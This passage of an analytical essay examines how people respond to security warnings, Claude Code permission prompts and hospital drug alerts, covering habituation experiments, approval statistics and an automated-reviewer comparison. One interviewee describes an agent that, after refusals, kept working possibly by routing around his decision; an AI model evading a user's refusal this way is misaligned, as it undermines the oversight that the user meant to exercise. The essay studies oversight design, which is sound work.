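The rates for malware and phishing are unusually informative because Akhawe and Felt considered false alarms on those lists rare enough to ignore. Almost every warning therefore concerned a real danger, so p in the earlier formula is close to 1 and the approval rate is roughly 1 minus the catch rate. Users who saw a malware warning thus turned back from about 93% of dangerous sites in Firefox and 77% in Chrome, far more than security experts expected of ordinary users at the time.

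Chrome's lower figure may partly reflect when it showed the warning. If a well-known news site carried an advertisement from a malicious source, Chrome blocked the whole page and warned the user, while Firefox silently blocked the advertisement. Akhawe and Felt suggested that people disbelieved Chrome's warning because they trusted the site. The warning's click-through rate varied from 11% to 25% from week to week, which fits this explanation because the contents of the list kept changing.

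Certificate warnings are harder to interpret because nobody knows how many were false alarms. Firefox saved an exception once the user had made it, whereas Chrome showed the warning again on every visit, so the gap of 37 percentage points between the two browsers need not mean that Chrome's users were careless. Suppose someone meets two sites with bad certificates, leaves the first and visits the second nine times. In Firefox she sees two warnings and clicks through one, a rate of 50%. For the same visits in Chrome, she sees ten and clicks through nine, a rate of 90%.

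Errors that users cannot bypass also widened the gap. Chrome came with a list of sites, including Google, PayPal and Twitter, that required secure connections or whose certificates it could check against stored information. If a listed site's certificate failed, Chrome showed an error page with no button to continue. Such pages made up 20% of Chrome's certificate warnings and 1% of Firefox's. Like rm's refusal to delete `/`, they block something that hardly anyone has a good reason to do. A payment site that can't prove its identity is either under attack or broken, and its owner has a strong reason to fix it quickly.

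Akhawe and Felt left these errors out of their click-through rates because the user had no decision to make. Chrome's rate therefore excluded many of the sites where people would probably have been most careful, which alone could account for up to 15 of the 37 points. Protecting users this way can therefore raise the published click-through rate and make them seem more reckless.

The number of clicks seemed to matter little. Chrome's users passed malware warnings more often than Firefox's users did, even though Chrome's warning took two clicks and Firefox's took one. They also passed certificate warnings more often, and there Chrome's took one click and Firefox's took three. About 85% of people who reached the last dialog of Firefox's certificate warning confirmed it. Akhawe and Felt suggested that people make one decision when they see the warning and then carry it out, however many clicks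 it takes.

People with technical skills often heeded warnings less. Linux users clicked through 34.8% of Firefox's phishing warnings, compared with 8.9% for Windows users. Malware for Linux is rare, but phishing works on any system. Among people running Chrome's nightly test version, the click-through rate for malware warnings was 54.8%, more than twice the normal rate. However, Linux users clicked through fewer of Chrome's malware warnings than Windows users did. Akhawe and Felt assumed that these groups were more skilled and could not check this. Still, the finding gives little reason to expect that programmers will read an agent's prompts more carefully than other people would.

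Users also paid less attention to frequent warnings. In Chrome, 56% of certificate warnings appeared because the browser didn't recognise the certificate's issuer. Users clicked through 81.8% of these warnings, about half of them within 1.7 seconds. Expired certificates caused 17.6% of the warnings. Users clicked through 57.4% of those, about half of them within 2.7 seconds.

Either fatigue or surprise would produce this pattern. Regular visitors to a site whose certificate has an unrecognised issuer expect the warning because they see it on every visit, whereas an expired certificate interrupts a visit to a site that used to work. The comparison is also between kinds of error, not between people who see many warnings and people who see few. Some users were clearly thinking about what they did. In 21% of cases where Firefox's last dialog opened, the user unticked the box that would have made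 the exception permanent.

### Chrome's redesign

Google later redesigned Chrome's certificate warning. It changed the title from "The site's security certificate is not trusted!" to "Your connection is not private" and removed the technical terms from the explanation below. A bright blue button took the user back to safety. To continue to the site, the user first had to click "Advanced", which revealed a plain text link.

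In *Improving SSL Warnings*, Felt, Ainslie and colleagues describe a test from the summer of 2014 of new warning text with and without a new layout. They assigned users of Chrome's test versions to different warnings essentially at random and measured adherence, the share of warnings after which the user did not go on to the site. Adherence was 30.9% with the old warning, 32.1% with the new text in the old layout, and 58.3% with both the new text and the new layout. The layout accounted for nearly all of the gain.

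After Google released the new warning to everyone in August 2014, adherence rose from 37% to 62%. It was still 61% several months later, so the gain wasn't just a novelty effect. Most users saw at most one of these warnings a month, so they had little opportunity to get used to them.

The researchers' main goal was for people to understand the warning, and they did not achieve it. They asked survey respondents whether ignoring it while checking email might let a hacker read the email or give the computer malware. Only 49.2% chose the right answer, about what guessing would produce, although the old text did worse at 37.7%. People heeded the new warning without understanding it. This is a reason for caution about Microsoft's test of its new UAC prompts, since how well people can explain a prompt and how well they respond to it can evidently change independently.

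The higher adherence that Felt and colleagues measured doesn't necessarily mean more safety, because they couldn't tell attacks from false alarms and counted a person who turned back from a harmless site as a success. They also worried that some people would miss the "Advanced" link and switch to another browser. They couldn't count these people directly, but they monitored Chrome's help pages for complaints about a missing link and found none.

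Malkin and Egelman (2018), in *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings*, asked more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users to explain their responses to real warnings as they encountered them. Users gave many reasons, which varied with the situation. Unlike some older research, the study found no single dominant failure, such as habituation, behind poor decisions. Repetition may still explain much of how people respond to prompts they see many times a day, but it doesn't explain most responses to warnings they rarely see.

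### Claude Code's permission prompts

Claude Code is an agent from Anthropic that writes and runs software on a developer's computer. Developers may see dozens or hundreds of its permission prompts a day. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of them. *Let the Agent Do It?* cites an earlier Anthropic figure of 93%.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in these numbers. It published them while announcing that automated review would replace manual approval as the default on most of its subscription plans, and evidence that manual approval works badly supports that change. The same post includes customer stories, a comparison that favours Anthropic over its competitor OpenAI and an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers missed most of the dangerous commands. The usage figures come from Anthropic's own records, and the company explains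 little about how it calculated them. They may still be accurate, and they are the most detailed figures on how people use an agent's permission settings.

Anthropic acknowledged that most of the prompts were probably for safe, routine commands, but took the high approval rate to suggest that many users approve by reflex. But as the example of the four reviewers showed, a perfect reviewer could have the same rate. Anthropic's second piece of evidence is that the users who refuse only 3% of permission prompts reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which at least shows that they are willing to refuse.

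People could reject plans more often than commands even if they read both carefully. A plan can be unsatisfactory in many ways, and sending it back for revision is a normal part of the work. A command such as running the project's tests seldom deserves a refusal. People probably do pay more attention to plans, since plans come up less often and involve choices on which they have opinions, but the two rates alone can't establish that.

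The settings are better evidence, because someone who turns off a prompt will certainly not read it. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one allow rule for Bash, the shell in which Claude Code runs commands. That share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Some rules are narrow, but Anthropic says that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow an interpreter such as Python, a program that carries out whatever code it receives. A user who has allowed every Python command will see no prompt before this one, which deletes Ana's home folder:

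`python -c "import shutil; shutil.rmtree('/home/ana')"`

Anthropic does not make clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those with a rule. If they are shares of all active users, almost half of users had in effect switched off the prompt for shell commands, and nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote one that lets almost anything through. If they are shares of users with a rule, about a quarter of all users had in effect switched off the prompt, and about half of those who wrote a rule wrote one that broad. Many who wrote these broad rules may not have realised how much they allowed, since a rule about Python looks much narrower than it is. The rules have the same flaw as Windows 7's silent approvals, because a trusted program runs without a prompt and then carries out an untrusted instruction. Auto mode, Anthropic's automated review, ignores such broad rules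 while it is on.

Anthropic also reports that 62% of users had at some point used bypass mode, which turns the prompts off, or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command. This figure is a weak measure of rejection because it combines people who silenced one routine command with people who let the agent do everything. The clearest sign of rejection is that 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. The 97% approval rate excludes whatever the agent did without asking in those sessions and every command that an allow rule let through.

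By comparison, Vista users had UAC switched off in 12% of sessions. Two differences between the products probably matter most. Vista users saw a prompt in half their sessions or fewer, whereas a developer using Claude Code may see a hundred in a day. Microsoft also hid the setting that turns UAC off, while Claude Code offers "don't ask again" when the user is most annoyed.

### The reasons practitioners give

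*Let the Agent Do It?* adds users' own explanations. Between June and August 2026, the researchers interviewed 18 software practitioners who use coding agents, most of whom use Claude Code. They then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions.

Of those 107, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% that they skim them and 20.6% that they approve by default. Respondents could choose more than one answer. Many look only for particular details, such as the name of the file. One interviewee found careful reading exhausting, and another said that stopping every ten seconds to click defeats the purpose of a tool meant to save time. A third had worried about permissions but stopped caring after seeing similar requests again and again. Deadlines also made people less careful, and one person with three hours to deliver some work didn't read the requests.

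These accounts support the idea of fatigue, but respondents still check some requests more closely than others. About 77% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% said they do so when a request is unexpected. About 69% are less willing to allow deletion than other actions, and 23% would never allow it. One interviewee, whose agent had asked to delete the whole C drive, said he prefers to delete anything necessary himself.

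If people behave this way, they could catch most obvious deletions even though they approve 97% of prompts. But the answers come from volunteers describing their own behaviour, and people tend to overestimate how careful they are. The strategy also depends on recognising the dangerous request, and a deletion inside a script called `setup.py` doesn't stand out to a skimming programmer the way `rm -rf` does.

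Some people approve prompts quickly because they rely on other protection. In the survey, 82% were more willing to grant permission in an isolated environment, where the agent can reach only part of the computer. About half set limits before the agent starts, and about half check its work at the end. Checking afterwards is a reasonable substitute for reading prompts when the worst outcome is bad code, but not when a command could destroy the only copy of something.

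A refusal may also achieve less than the usage data suggest. One interviewee refused several requests while an agent was debugging a program. The agent stopped asking but kept working, and he couldn't tell whether it had found an acceptable alternative or a way around his decision. In a count of prompts, each of those refusals is a success for the guardrail. But he may have meant that the agent should give up the whole approach, while the software applied each refusal to a single command.

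### Why people heed some warnings and not others

People turned back from 77% of Chrome's malware warnings, but they refuse only 3% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Accuracy is probably the main reason for the difference. The malware warnings were almost always right, while most permission prompts concern actions the user wants.

How much people lose by refusing also matters, and warnings work best where the safe choice is easy. Someone who leaves a suspicious web page can often find the same thing elsewhere, but refusing a UAC prompt means not getting the program they were trying to install, and refusing an agent's command holds up a task they gave it.

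Chrome's redesign shows that adherence depends on more than a warning's accuracy and the inconvenience of heeding it, since adherence nearly doubled in the experiment while both stayed roughly the same. The experiment is also the strongest evidence of cause and effect in the usage data, because the other comparisons involve different products, users and dangers all at once. But steering people towards the safe choice through layout suits only some prompts. It does little harm if the safe choice is to leave a web page. If Claude Code made refusal the bright blue button and hid approval behind "Advanced", it would mostly obstruct commands that its users need.

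The reasons people switch prompts off differ somewhat from the reasons they ignore them. Users approved about nine in ten UAC prompts but left UAC on, probably in part because the switch was hidden. Cutting unnecessary prompts at their source, as software makers did after Vista, removes the reason to switch UAC off.

Except for browsers' malware and phishing warnings, the usage data don't measure how often users catch a harmful action. Anthropic came closest when it had a model grade real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, on the level of deleting rows from a company's live database. So people sometimes let serious damage through. But the sample included only flagged sessions, so the share among all sessions could be much lower. To calculate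 how often users catch such actions, Anthropic would also have to count the equally harmful ones that users refused.

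## Controlled experiments: what repetition does to attention

Usage data can't easily show whether repetition itself makes people careless, because the prompts people see most often also tend to be harmless. An experimenter can separate the effects of repetition and harmlessness by deciding how many prompts each person sees before the one that matters. Few researchers used to do this. *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, by Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, reviewed eleven earlier studies of habituation to security warnings, seven of which had only inferred that it occurred. In one of the seven, 81% of participants ignored a warning about a download, and just over half of those people later said they had done so because they see warnings every day. That may be the real reason, but they may also have been making an excuse.

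### A week in a brain scanner

Vance and colleagues measured habituation directly. In the first of their two experiments, 15 people aged 19 to 29 spent half an hour in a brain scanner on each of five consecutive days. They looked at 260 images a day, most of them security warnings. Each of the 40 warnings appeared four times a day. Participants rated how serious the warnings were while an eye tracker counted their fixations, the moments when the eyes rest on one spot.

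The average warning drew 9.1 fixations on the first day and 7.35 on the fifth. Within a day, each repetition reduced the number by about a quarter of a fixation, and people regained roughly half of the loss overnight. Activity in the brain's visual areas also fell with repetition and partly recovered between days, but the recovery was no longer significant by the fifth day.

Each image stayed on the screen for three seconds, so participants saved no time by looking less closely, but they still did. In *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs*, an earlier report on the same experiment, Vance, Kirwan and colleagues stress that attention had dropped sharply by the second viewing. They conclude that habituation is an automatic response of the brain rather than wilful carelessness. If so, the harmlessness of most prompts can't fully explain why people rush through them,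 because attention fades even when rushing gains people nothing.

But a shorter look at a familiar warning may be reasonable. The wording of each warning stayed the same all week, so by the tenth viewing there was nothing left to learn from it. The scans show that people look less at repeated warnings, but participants had nothing to approve or refuse, so the study didn't test whether they would let more danger through.

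Half of the warnings were polymorphic, meaning their appearance changed from one viewing to the next. They might have a red background or an added symbol, or jiggle or grow as they appeared. These changes slowed the decline in participants' fixations by about a third within a day and about a fifth over the week, but did not stop it.

### Three weeks of warnings on a phone

The second experiment did measure decisions. Vance and colleagues set up an app store and asked students to download and rank three apps each weekday for three weeks, on their own Android phones. Before each download, the store listed the permissions the app requested. Four permissions were forbidden: charging purchases to the student's credit card, deleting their photos, recording from the microphone at any time, and selling their browsing data. Students had to pass a quiz on these four before starting. They were also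 told that the researchers had no connection with the store and couldn't vouch for its apps.

Vance and colleagues analyzed data from 102 students, who each saw about 70 warnings, of which about 26 listed a forbidden permission. They measured how often the students refused these risky apps. Over the three weeks, the refusal rate fell from 87% to 55% among the 55 students whose warnings always looked the same, and from 87% to 76% among the 47 whose warnings changed in appearance.

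Students were more likely to refuse a risky app after at least a day without warnings. The estimate is imprecise, but it fits the overnight recovery seen in the scanner. A developer who answers 70 permission prompts in an afternoon doesn't get a day's break between them.

Habituation may not explain the whole decline. The researchers had checked that the apps were safe, so a student who installed a forbidden one suffered no harm and could reasonably conclude that the rule didn't matter. Students probably also lost interest in the task. But these explanations apply equally to both groups, so they don't account for the final gap of 21 percentage points between them. Vance and colleagues assigned the two designs at random, which makes this gap the best evidence that a changing appearance helps people make safer decisions.

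A company that wanted the same benefit would have to keep making new designs. The experiment used 16 designs and switched to a new set of four every four days. The analysis also covered only the risky warnings, so it doesn't show whether the changing design made students refuse more of the safe apps too.

### Designs that work once and designs that keep working

Designers can keep people's attention on a prompt by changing its appearance or by making people do something with the part that matters. *Your Attention Please* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2013) tested both kinds of design, first on people who saw a dialog only once. The participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks, and believed they were reviewing games. One of the game sites appeared to need Microsoft's Silverlight software, and a convincing imitation of a Windows dialog asked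 2,277 people whether to install it. The dialog gave the publisher's name as "Microsoft" for some people and "Miicr0s0ft" for others.

With an ordinary dialog that displayed the publisher's name, 63% of people installed the software from Microsoft and 61% installed it from an impostor. Other participants had to retype the publisher's name before they could click the install button. Of these, 60% installed it from Microsoft and only 32% from the impostor. Retyping therefore helped people tell the two publishers apart rather than just discouraging all installs.

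A delay alone seems less useful. In a second experiment, Bravo-Lillo and colleagues compared delays of five and ten seconds in a dialog that asked for permission to read files. The longer delay discouraged people from granting harmless requests about as much as dangerous ones, although each group had fewer than 40 people.

Bravo-Lillo and colleagues then tested how well the designs worked under repetition. They asked 872 people to answer as many pop-up dialogs as they could in five minutes. Each dialog contained a line of text with a running count of the dialogs answered, and only the Yes button worked. Halfway through, the No button began to work as well, and the line changed to an instruction to press No to finish early, so anyone still reading it had a good reason to comply.

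With the ordinary dialog, 14% pressed No the first time they saw the new message, and about 60% never did. Answering many more than 22 dialogs beforehand made little difference, so people lost most of their attention within the first 22. Printing the line in yellow on black had worked well on people who saw the Silverlight dialog once, but here only 15% responded to it at once. That share rose to 58% among people who had to swipe the mouse across the line before they could press Yes, and to 73% among those who had to retype it.

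The failure of the yellow text suggests that a prompt tested on people who see it once may not work on people who see it often. Chrome's redesigned certificate warning stayed effective for months, but most users saw it no more than once a month. The same bright button might be much less effective in a tool that prompts people every few minutes.

The better designs take time. The median person needed 37 seconds to work out the first swipe, but less than five after practice. At five seconds each, 100 prompts a day would take a developer about eight minutes, which is tolerable. Retyping takes longer, and it helps only if the text reveals the danger, which `python3 setup.py` does not.

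### The number of repetitions, and a failed part of the replication

The 2013 experiment couldn't show how much of the failure was due to repetition, because everyone had answered many dialogs before the message changed. *Harder to Ignore?* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2014) tested the effect of repetition by changing the message after one, three or 20 dialogs, or after 150 seconds of answering them. With the ordinary dialog, repetition cut the share of people who responded to the new message to about a third. Some of the other designs also became less effective, but swiping and retyping, which made people interact with the changed text, did not.

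Busse, Fahl and colleagues (2019), in *Replication*, used the original software to repeat part of this experiment with 570 people, testing only the ordinary dialog and the swipe. The table shows how many people pressed No the first time the message told them to, calculated from the paper's counts for both studies.

| Dialogs answered before the change | Ordinary, 2014 | Ordinary, 2019 | Swipe, 2014 | Swipe, 2019 |
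|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 28% | 58% | 55% |
| 3 | 40% | 22% | 58% | 44% |
| 20 | 21% | 15% | 55% | 37% |

The swipe beat the ordinary dialog every time, but in 2019, unlike before, it became less effective with repetition. With about 90 people in each group, a fall from 55% to 37% is unlikely to be due to chance. Plausibly, people can learn to swipe across a line without reading it, just as they learn to click without reading. They can't easily retype a line without reading it, so retyping may well be more robust. But Busse and colleagues didn't test retyping, and the evidence for it still comes from the team that designed it.

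Repetition also explains less of the failure than readers might infer from the threefold drop. After a single dialog, with almost no time to form a habit, 53% of people in the first study and 72% in the second missed the new message. The instructions told participants to answer as many dialogs as they could, so skipping the text was a sensible way to do the job. Many people who use an AI agent to save time have a similar reason to answer dialogs without reading them.

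### Money at risk

Those participants lost only the chance to stop early if they missed the message. Busse and colleagues therefore ran a larger experiment, with 1,236 people in the analysis, in which a wrong answer could cost money. Participants had to accept messages signed by the University of Bonn and refuse those signed by "Unknown". Some earned 2.5 or 10 cents for each correct acceptance, up to 50 cents, and lost everything they had earned if they accepted a message from "Unknown". The researchers eventually offered everyone the full amount, but the participants didn't know that at the time.

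The bonus lowered the share of unknown messages that people wrongly accepted by 12 percentage points at the lower rate and 14 at the higher. The difference was clearest among people who had seen 20 harmless messages first. The median person in that group accepted the first unknown message when no money was at risk, but never accepted one when money was. Since 50 cents was enough to have this effect, experiments without stakes probably make people look more careless than they are when they have something to lose.

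With the ordinary dialog, the rate of wrong acceptances was 16 percentage points higher after 20 harmless messages than after one. But Busse and colleagues also made unknown messages rarer in the groups with more repetition. Unknown messages made up about half of the later messages for people who had started with one harmless message, and about one in 20 for people who had started with 20. The increase therefore combines habituation with the effect of rarity, which also makes people miss targets in baggage screening. The swipe removed almost all of the increase in this experiment but not in the replication, so whether it resists repetition is still unsettled.

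### Routine notifications and a later warning

In all these experiments, people got used to a prompt and then saw the same prompt with different content. Habituation could do more harm if it also affected warnings that people had never seen. Vance, Eargle and colleagues tested this in *The Fog of Warnings* with 600 people from Mechanical Turk. Participants had ten seconds to decide whether each picture of Batman on a web page was a photograph or a cartoon. After each picture, a small notification reported their score, and they had to click "continue".

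At some point, one of four Firefox security messages appeared instead. Half of the participants saw it after their first picture, before any notifications, and the other half saw it after 14 notifications. Two of the messages, a request for the user's location and a request to install an add-on, looked much like the notification. The other two, about saving a program and opening a spreadsheet that contained macros (small programs), looked quite different. Participants were using their own computers, and many believed that a website had really triggered the message, including one who wrote that they panicked for a second.

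Clicking through 14 harmless notifications made people more likely to grant the location request, a kind of box they had not yet seen in the experiment. The odds Vance and colleagues estimated correspond to about 25% of people granting it without earlier notifications and 46% after them. For the add-on, the figures are about 25% and 39%, with weaker evidence of a real difference. People were no more likely to accept the two messages that looked different.

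Tiredness could have produced the same result, so Vance and colleagues showed a fifth group a picture of a yellow duck instead of a security message. After 14 notifications, people dismissed the duck about as quickly as they did at the start, but responded to the location request about a second faster. If tiredness or general practice at the task had caused the change, responses to the duck should have changed too. The duck is a good control for speed but a weaker one for judgement, because dismissing it doesn't require a decision.

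The evidence that similarity matters is less conclusive than the evidence that habituation carries over. The four messages differed in content as well as appearance, and people routinely share their location for good reasons. Only about 3% of people who had seen no earlier notifications agreed to save the program, so with 60 people in each group the experiment could easily have missed a moderate rise. People also reacted somewhat faster to that message after the notifications, although Vance and colleagues counted this as no effect. A better test would show the same request in two different designs.

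Even so, the result is a problem for any tool that asks about harmless and catastrophic actions in the same box. Suppose an agent asks permission to list a folder, run a test and delete a customer database, each time in the same box and with the same key for "yes". The developer may never have seen a request to delete a database, but they have answered that box thousands of times, and each harmless approval was practice for approving the dangerous one. Designers normally try to make the parts of a program look alike so that people can learn it quickly, but here that consistency makes the tool less safe.

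A tool could reserve a different-looking box, or a typed confirmation, for the few actions that could do serious damage. The software must recognise those actions and show the special prompt rarely, or it will become routine as well. A distinctive prompt suits commands that are dangerous but sometimes necessary, such as deleting a database that a company no longer needs, but a refusal is still better for `rm -rf /`.

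### Anthropic's 1,053 testers

Anthropic ran a similar experiment on an AI agent's permission prompts. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for what they thought was a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no effect, because only the text had changed.

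Only 143 of 1,053 testers (13.6%) refused the command. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. People caught about 17% of the commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat.

Anthropic also compared the testers and the automated reviewer command by command. The reviewer blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only 6 that the reviewer had let through. Testers caught about 5% of the 116 commands the reviewer missed, where a second check was most needed, compared with about 15% of the ones it blocked. Adding the testers to the automated reviewer would have raised the total catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

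With so many testers, 13.6% is a precise estimate of how this group behaved in this setting. But the setting gave them little reason to be careful, because they were working on code that wasn't theirs in an environment that existed only for the study. A tester who saw a command to delete everything could reasonably think that nothing of value would be lost and that the job was to finish the coding task. Approving the command under those conditions is a different error from approving the deletion of one's own work.

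The decline from 17% to 5% looks like habituation, but that interpretation depends on how the vendor chose when to show the dangerous command, which Anthropic doesn't explain. If the position was random, the comparison is a proper experiment. If, for example, the command appeared after a fixed time, the people who had answered 50 prompts by then would mostly be those who approve fastest, and they would catch fewer dangerous commands even if repetition had no effect. Anthropic also doesn't report how many testers were in the late group. The other experiments make some real decline likely, but its size is uncertain.

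More important, testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early in their sessions. If Anthropic had eliminated fatigue, they would still have caught only about 17%. Some testers may have already formed the habit of approving prompts in their own work with agents, and others may never have intended to read them.

A catch rate is also hard to interpret without a false alarm rate. Someone who refused 13.6% of all prompts at random would catch 13.6% of the dangerous ones. Users of Claude Code refuse about 3% of prompts in ordinary work, so the testers probably did better than chance. But Anthropic doesn't report what share of safe commands the testers refused, or how many the automated reviewer would have blocked in the same sessions.

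Since each tester saw only one dangerous command, the result can't show whether one tester in seven reads every prompt or all testers read only one prompt in seven. In the first case, a company could catch more dangerous commands by choosing its reviewers well, but in the second it would have to change the prompts or the work.

Finally, Anthropic was testing its own product. It doesn't list the commands it used, and the choice of commands could easily affect the gap between people and the reviewer. The gap is so wide that it would probably still appear in a fairer test, but an outside group would have to run one to establish how wide it is.

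### What paid participants can stand in for

In all the experiments, catch rates fell as prompts accumulated, whether people were ranking apps, clicking through pop-ups or writing code. The starting rates differed greatly. Students on their own phones refused 87% of risky apps at first, whereas Anthropic's testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in their sessions. The students had passed a quiz on what to refuse, and more than a third of their warnings called for a refusal. The testers didn't know the prompts were of interest, and each saw only one dangerous command.

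The people in Yan's permission experiment, who caught 60% of overreaching actions, were in between. Judging requests was their whole task, and 7 of the 18 requests went too far. These comparisons are between different experiments, so they can't prove what caused the differences, but they suggest that reviewers' catch rates depend at least as much on knowing what to look for and expecting to find it as on how many prompts they have already seen.

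Operators with a live database may be more careful than paid participants, because they usually know the system and will have to explain any damage. Bravo-Lillo notes in his thesis, *Improving Computer Security Dialogs* (2014), that people take more risks in a laboratory experiment than in daily life. But operators may also be less careful, because they may answer prompts for months rather than minutes, with real deadlines, and meet a catastrophic command once in thousands of prompts or never. No experiment here lasted longer than three weeks or made dangerous prompts nearly that rare. The 13.6% figure is therefore not a reliable estimate of the share of catastrophic commands that operators catch, which could be higher or lower.

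*Your Attention Please*, by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues, describes an older banking experiment that gives some idea of how much a personal stake matters. Participants logged in to a bank's website while the experimenters added increasingly alarming signs that it was unsafe. Two thirds of the people playing a role ignored every sign, compared with one third of those using their own passwords.

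## Hospital trials: blocking an order, questioning it, or asking for the patient's name again

Hospital doctors order drugs and tests through software that interrupts them with alerts about allergies, doses and dangerous combinations. Unlike the participants in the laboratory experiments, these doctors are professionals doing their own work, and a wrong response to an alert can injure a patient. Researchers have randomly assigned clinicians to different alerts and followed them for months.

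Most of these alerts are soft stops, which clinicians can dismiss to continue with the order. A hard stop blocks the order until someone else agrees. The override rate, the share of alerts that clinicians dismiss, is the hospital equivalent of the approval rate.

### Override rates, and whether the overrides were right

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, in which average override rates ranged from 46.2% to 96.2%. In many of the studies, pharmacists or doctors also went through patients' records to judge whether the overrides were appropriate, a check missing from the usage data on Windows and Claude Code. The share they judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%.

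Some of that spread comes from the kind of alert. In an outpatient study by Nanji and colleagues, which the review includes, clinicians overrode 77% of allergy alerts and 60% of drug-interaction alerts. Reviewers approved of 92% of the allergy overrides but only 12% of the interaction overrides. Clinicians therefore wrongly dismissed about 6% of all allergy alerts and 53% of all interaction alerts, although the override rates alone would suggest that allergy alerts were the bigger problem.

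Each research team also wrote its own criteria for an appropriate override, so the results aren't comparable between hospitals, even though reviewers within a study usually agreed. For interaction alerts, the share of overrides judged appropriate ranged from 0% in one study to 95% in another. The evidence of harm from inappropriate overrides is stronger, since all five studies that looked for it reported more adverse drug effects after them.

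### Finding the alerts that misfire

Prescribers at a large hospital in Alabama overrode 98.9% of the 101,492 drug allergy alerts they saw in 2023, according to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026). Only 9.7% of the alerts were for the exact drug recorded as the patient's allergy, and the rest were for related drugs. In 70% of cases the patient had already received the drug that set off the alert, and in 52% they had received it after someone recorded the allergy. Masud and colleagues suggest that the hospital could perhaps safely suppress between 52% and 70% of the alerts, because these patients presumably tolerate the drug.

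The details of an alert made almost no difference to how often prescribers overrode it. They overrode 98.5% of alerts when the recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening and 98.9% when it wasn't. They also overrode 98.8% of alerts for patients with no record of having received the drug. If prescribers had been weighing each case, they would probably have hesitated more over those patients. Doctors at the hospital told the researchers informally that they often know when an alert is coming and pick a meaningless reason for overriding it, such as the default one.

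A few badly designed alerts can cause much of the trouble. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 of about 1,500 interruptive alerts at the Mayo Clinic accounted for nearly half of all overrides in the first half of 2023. The count excluded allergy and interaction alerts. The worst alert reminded doctors to verify the drugs a patient had been taking at home. It appeared 303,166 times in six months, and staff overrode it 99% of the time. It often appeared because a doctor had opened the list before the pharmacist finished with it.

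An alert can also start to misfire without being changed. One Mayo alert warned staff that a patient wasn't under the right isolation precautions for an infection. It became much more frequent in April 2023, around the time the clinic stopped requiring everyone to wear masks. A technical group found no fault in the alert's logic and no recent change to it.

Four of the eight alerts that produced the most overrides month after month existed to satisfy regulations, and staff overrode those four between 86% and 96% of the time. Regulation can keep a guardrail switched on for years even if people ignore it, much as the POSIX standard kept some of rm's defaults in place.

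### Blocking the order

Warfarin prevents blood clots, and patients who take it with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole are much more likely to bleed. Brian Strom of the University of Pennsylvania called this "one of the very, very few drug interactions that have been shown to matter" in Penn Medicine's account of his trial. The trial tested whether a block would stop clinicians from ordering both drugs.

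From August 2006 to February 2007, the team randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians at two Philadelphia medical centres to the block or to the usual practice, in which a pharmacist intervened. The block was nearly a hard stop. Clinicians who believed a patient needed both drugs could get the order through only by calling the pharmacy, a step made deliberately inconvenient.

The clinicians wrote 8,826 prescriptions for one drug or the other, and these set off 342 alerts. The team counted a response as desired if the clinician didn't reorder the drug within ten minutes. This happened after 57.2% of the blocks (111 of 194), compared with 13.5% of the alerts under the usual practice (20 of 148).

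The university's ethics board had at first rejected the trial because the block seemed so certain to work that it would be unethical to deny it to half the clinicians. Six months in, the board stopped the trial because the block had delayed urgent treatment for four patients, two of whom needed the antibiotic and two warfarin. None came to harm.

The trial's main measure could not detect this problem. A doctor who gave up on a drug that the patient needed would have counted as a success, just as someone who turned back from a harmless website did in Google's test of Chrome's warnings. Compared with usual practice, the block changed about 85 decisions and caused four known delays. Whether it did more good than harm depends on how many of those 85 patients would otherwise have bled, but the trial's main results count orders rather than bleeds.

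Afterwards, the hospitals relied on pharmacists to call the doctor. According to Penn Medicine, about 300 patients a year still received both drugs, sometimes for good reason, as with some HIV patients. Unlike rm's refusal to delete `/`, the block impeded legitimate orders, some of them urgent.

### Demanding an answer

Strom's group began another trial in the same month with a weaker guardrail, this time for warfarin combined with non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs, common painkillers such as ibuprofen. This combination is also risky. The 16-month trial, reported in *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010), assigned 1,963 clinicians either to a commercial alert that only displayed a warning or to a custom alert that they had to answer.

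Clinicians dropped the order after 25% of the alerts that demanded an answer and 28% of those that didn't. This gives no sign that demanding an answer helped, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit or harm.

The two trials involved different drugs, so the comparison between them isn't an experiment. But a question that clinicians could answer alone had no measurable effect, while a block that required them to make a phone call quadrupled the desired responses. The block was more inconvenient and also involved another person, and the trial can't separate these effects.

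### Asking who the patient is

Doctors sometimes order the right drug for the wrong patient. This is the medical error most like deleting the wrong database. Researchers have tested a guardrail against it that closely resembles typed confirmation.

Staff seldom report orders placed for the wrong patient, so Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues used hospital records to count them in *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders* (2013). They searched for cases in which a clinician placed an order for one patient, cancelled it within ten minutes and placed it for another patient within the next ten minutes. They contacted the clinicians about 223 of these cases and found that 170 were wrong-patient orders. By this measure, clinicians at four hospitals placed 5,246 wrong-patient orders in 2009. Columbia University's *Our Impact* gives the rate as 58 in every 100,000 orders. Voluntary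 reports had suggested about nine wrong-patient orders a year for an average hospital.
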